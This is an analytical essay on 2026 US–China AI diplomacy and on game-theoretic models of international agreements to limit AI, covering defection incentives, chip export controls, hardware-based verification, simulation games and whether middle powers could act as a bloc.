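During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue, planned an exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these among the eight outcomes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

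The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the reported remarks, he did not explain how either country would check this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control.

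The leaders still disagreed strongly on other questions. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

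| Agreement | Parties | Subject | Does it limit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries | General principles | Not specifically |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 24 by June 2026 | Supply chains | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | Cooperation and access | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Exchange of information | No |
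| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten Pax Silica members | Protecting technology and infrastructure | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions | Yes, for military use |

The only specific limit in the table is between two rivals. Neither gives up much by accepting it, since few commanders would want to hand a major operation to a machine. The supply agreements are between friendly countries and directed at others. They increase what these countries can secure by themselves, which could make them less willing to accept a global constraint set they dislike.

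### When leaving also brings a lead

An adapted version of the ten-country climate example shows how tempting it would be to leave such a constraint set. Suppose ten equal blocs have agreed to limit AI. As before, each bloc that complies loses 3 and brings every bloc a benefit of 1.2, here from lower risk. But a bloc outside the agreement now also gains a lead worth 0.2 for each bloc that complies. These numbers are illustrative.

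With all ten complying, each gets 9. A bloc that leaves while the other nine continue gets

9 × 1.2 + 9 × 0.2 = 12.6

It gains 3.6 by leaving, compared with 1.8 in the climate example, so the penalty needed to keep it in also doubles.

The lead also makes new members harder to bring in as the agreement grows. In the climate example, an outsider always lost 1.8 by joining. Here it loses 1.8 + 0.2k, where k is the number of blocs already complying, because it also gives up its lead over each of them.

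| Blocs already complying | Penalty needed to bring in another, climate | Penalty needed with a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

If each member can impose a penalty of 0.2 on an outsider, recruiting more members does not help, because each one adds as much to the outsider's lead as to the penalty. At 0.4 per member, nine members can barely keep the tenth from leaving, but eight can't get a ninth to join. At 0.6, five members are enough to make a sixth want to join, and the rest then have reason to follow.

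In this example, a bloc gains less by leaving with others than by leaving alone. Two blocs that left together would gain 2.2 each, three would gain 0.8 each, and four would lose 0.6 each. The payoff falls as the group grows because fewer blocs remain to reduce the risk and fall behind. That could change if the departing blocs could combine their chips and researchers, a possibility the example leaves out.

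It also assumes that the other nine would keep complying. Countries that feared a rival's military lead might well drop their own limits. If they all did, the bloc that left would get 0 instead of 12.6 and would regret leaving. This threat is more believable than in the climate example, because a country that drops its AI limits may be able to catch up, while dropping its emissions cuts would not protect it from a neighbour's pollution. But the threat won't deter a bloc that expects its lead to become too large for the others to close.

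### Chip controls as a penalty

Withholding advanced chips is probably the strongest penalty available to the United States and its partners. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

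However, these controls do little to encourage China to comply with a safety agreement, because China faces them whether or not it complies. Suppose access to the best chips is worth 4 to a bloc. If the other members sell chips only to blocs that comply, a bloc that leaves the agreement loses 4, which is more than the 3.6 it gains by leaving. If they refuse to sell to it in either case, it loses nothing extra by leaving. To use the controls as a penalty, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for verified limits.

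Such an offer may also become less valuable over time, because access to American chips gives the United States less bargaining power as China needs them less. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese state media emphasise how quickly the country's chipmakers are improving.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

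In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses this model to analyse the race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

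In the basic model, two identical countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A for being first, and the other gets B from using the technology later.

To see how the incentives work, suppose that A is 10 and B is 4, and that two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, while a country that accelerates alone always wins. Suppose also that AGI developed at the faster pace causes expected damage of c to both countries. One country's payoffs are then:

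| | Other keeps to the baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 7 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 10 − c | 7 − c |

If the other country accelerates, accelerating too is better by 3, whatever the value of c. If the other keeps to the baseline, accelerating is better only when c is below 3, and in that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 3, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because neither country wants to be the only one that holds back.

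Abraham and colleagues found something similar. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the race is already in this second category, known as a stag hunt. The essay assumes that two sides are deciding whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither does, both get 0. A side that builds an AI it can control gains W at the other's expense, but with probability q the builder loses control, which costs both sides D. If the other side holds back, building is worth

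(1 − q) × W − q × D

This is negative when q is above W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side should prefer mutual restraint whenever it puts the risk above 10%. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The fear of losing to the other side only explains why a side would build if it expected the other to, and does not affect this threshold.

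The RAND model and the essay describe mostly the same problem structure but differ on how dangerous decision-makers think the technology is. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, and that Xi has mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI. But company heads can't sign treaties, and both governments would have to consider the risk high enough to sign one. A reader's comment on the essay adds that leaders might value winning very highly, for instance because superintelligent AI could greatly extend their own lives. In that case, they would have to see a higher risk before signing.

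A stag hunt can also require a lot of trust. Under the same assumptions, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is about 81% when the risk is 12%, and 44% when the risk is 20%. The essay is right that verification and assurance are the hard part.

Trust is even harder with more than two developers. If four others are each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Both analyses also leave out allies who build a system together. Two friendly blocs that shared a system might find racing more attractive than either would alone.

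### Verification built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, examines one way to provide that assurance. Each AI chip would contain a separate processor that could verifiably report what the chip had done, or enforce rules on what it could do. Inspectors would oversee production, and an international body would keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

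Rival blocs might not trust each other's designs. One solution is to send everything through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let anyone cheat. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the chip, as long as the two blocs did not collude. That condition is a problem if the blocs are the United States and China and other countries fear that the two will exempt themselves from the rules.

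Cheating that involved many compromised chips would be easier to catch. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 5,000, by the same calculation, the chance would be about 99%. Secretly training a large model would probably require many compromised chips, but stealing a powerful model from a protected data centre might require only one, which random testing would almost certainly miss. A country could also secretly make chips without the extra processor or stockpile old ones, so intelligence agencies would have to look for those.

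Even imperfect verification gives a cheating bloc less time to build a lead, and quick detection deters cheating here as it does with the companies' conditional promises. If the payoffs in the ten-bloc example are yearly, a bloc that secretly breaks the limits for a year gains 3.6, then loses that gain within five months once the others drop their limits too. If the others find out after a month, the bloc loses its smaller gain in 12 days.

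Aarne and Petrie think comprehensive agreements based on such hardware could be stable under reasonable assumptions. That seems plausible if progress takes months or years and a lead can be closed. It is less convincing if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a few weeks' head start is decisive. The US–China incident channel might help a little, since each government could ask about a suspicious event before assuming the worst, but only if the other answers honestly.

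### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing exercises are another source of evidence about how rivals might behave. In Intelligence Rising, teams play leading AI companies and the governments of countries including the United States and China. They choose policies and research priorities, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

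They found that races between the teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These are patterns that facilitators noticed, so they aren't a reliable measure of how often blocs formed or broke up. Players also know that a game will end in a few hours and that nobody will hold them responsible for the result. The exercise is probably more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

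### Could middle powers act as a bloc?

The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues cite. All other countries together have about 10%. Restraint by these countries would therefore reduce the risk much less than in the example with ten equal blocs, and their influence depends on what they can offer or withhold.

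The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in a January 2026 speech in Davos that middle powers should act together, including on AI, so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". This assumes they can pool enough money, talent and customers to have an alternative to American and Chinese systems. A shared developer, like the European aircraft maker Airbus, could provide one. But the bargaining power it gave them would depend on how good its models were, and a competitive developer would also add another competitor to the AI race.

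*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more confrontational agreement that could start without either superpower. Members would ban the most dangerous research, restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. Countries that continued this research would face increasingly severe sanctions. The plan assumes that members control supplies and markets the superpowers need and are willing to bear the losses from cutting off access.

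The partners control some important supplies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korea produces much of the world's advanced memory. A country whose supply nobody can replace could hold up production alone, like a veto player, so a superpower would have to win over each such country. Where several countries can provide the same thing, it would need to persuade only one of them to leave the group.

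For now, these countries seem more interested in keeping their access to AI than in using this leverage. The US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and many Pax Silica members now want reassurance that they can keep using the best American models, Tanner and colleagues report. South Korea and Japan have signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting the same supply chains that a middle-power bloc might threaten to interrupt. According to Science and Technology Daily, a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that many middle powers were avoiding a choice between the two sides by "joining everything".

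That is a sensible policy for a country that wants good relations with both superpowers and cheap access to their technology. It also makes the country an unreliable member of any bloc that would have to give up that access to enforce a limit. In the ten-bloc example, eight members could make the last two join by each imposing a penalty of 0.6. If the United States offered four of the eight enough to stop imposing it, the total penalty would fall to 2.4, too little to make either outsider join.
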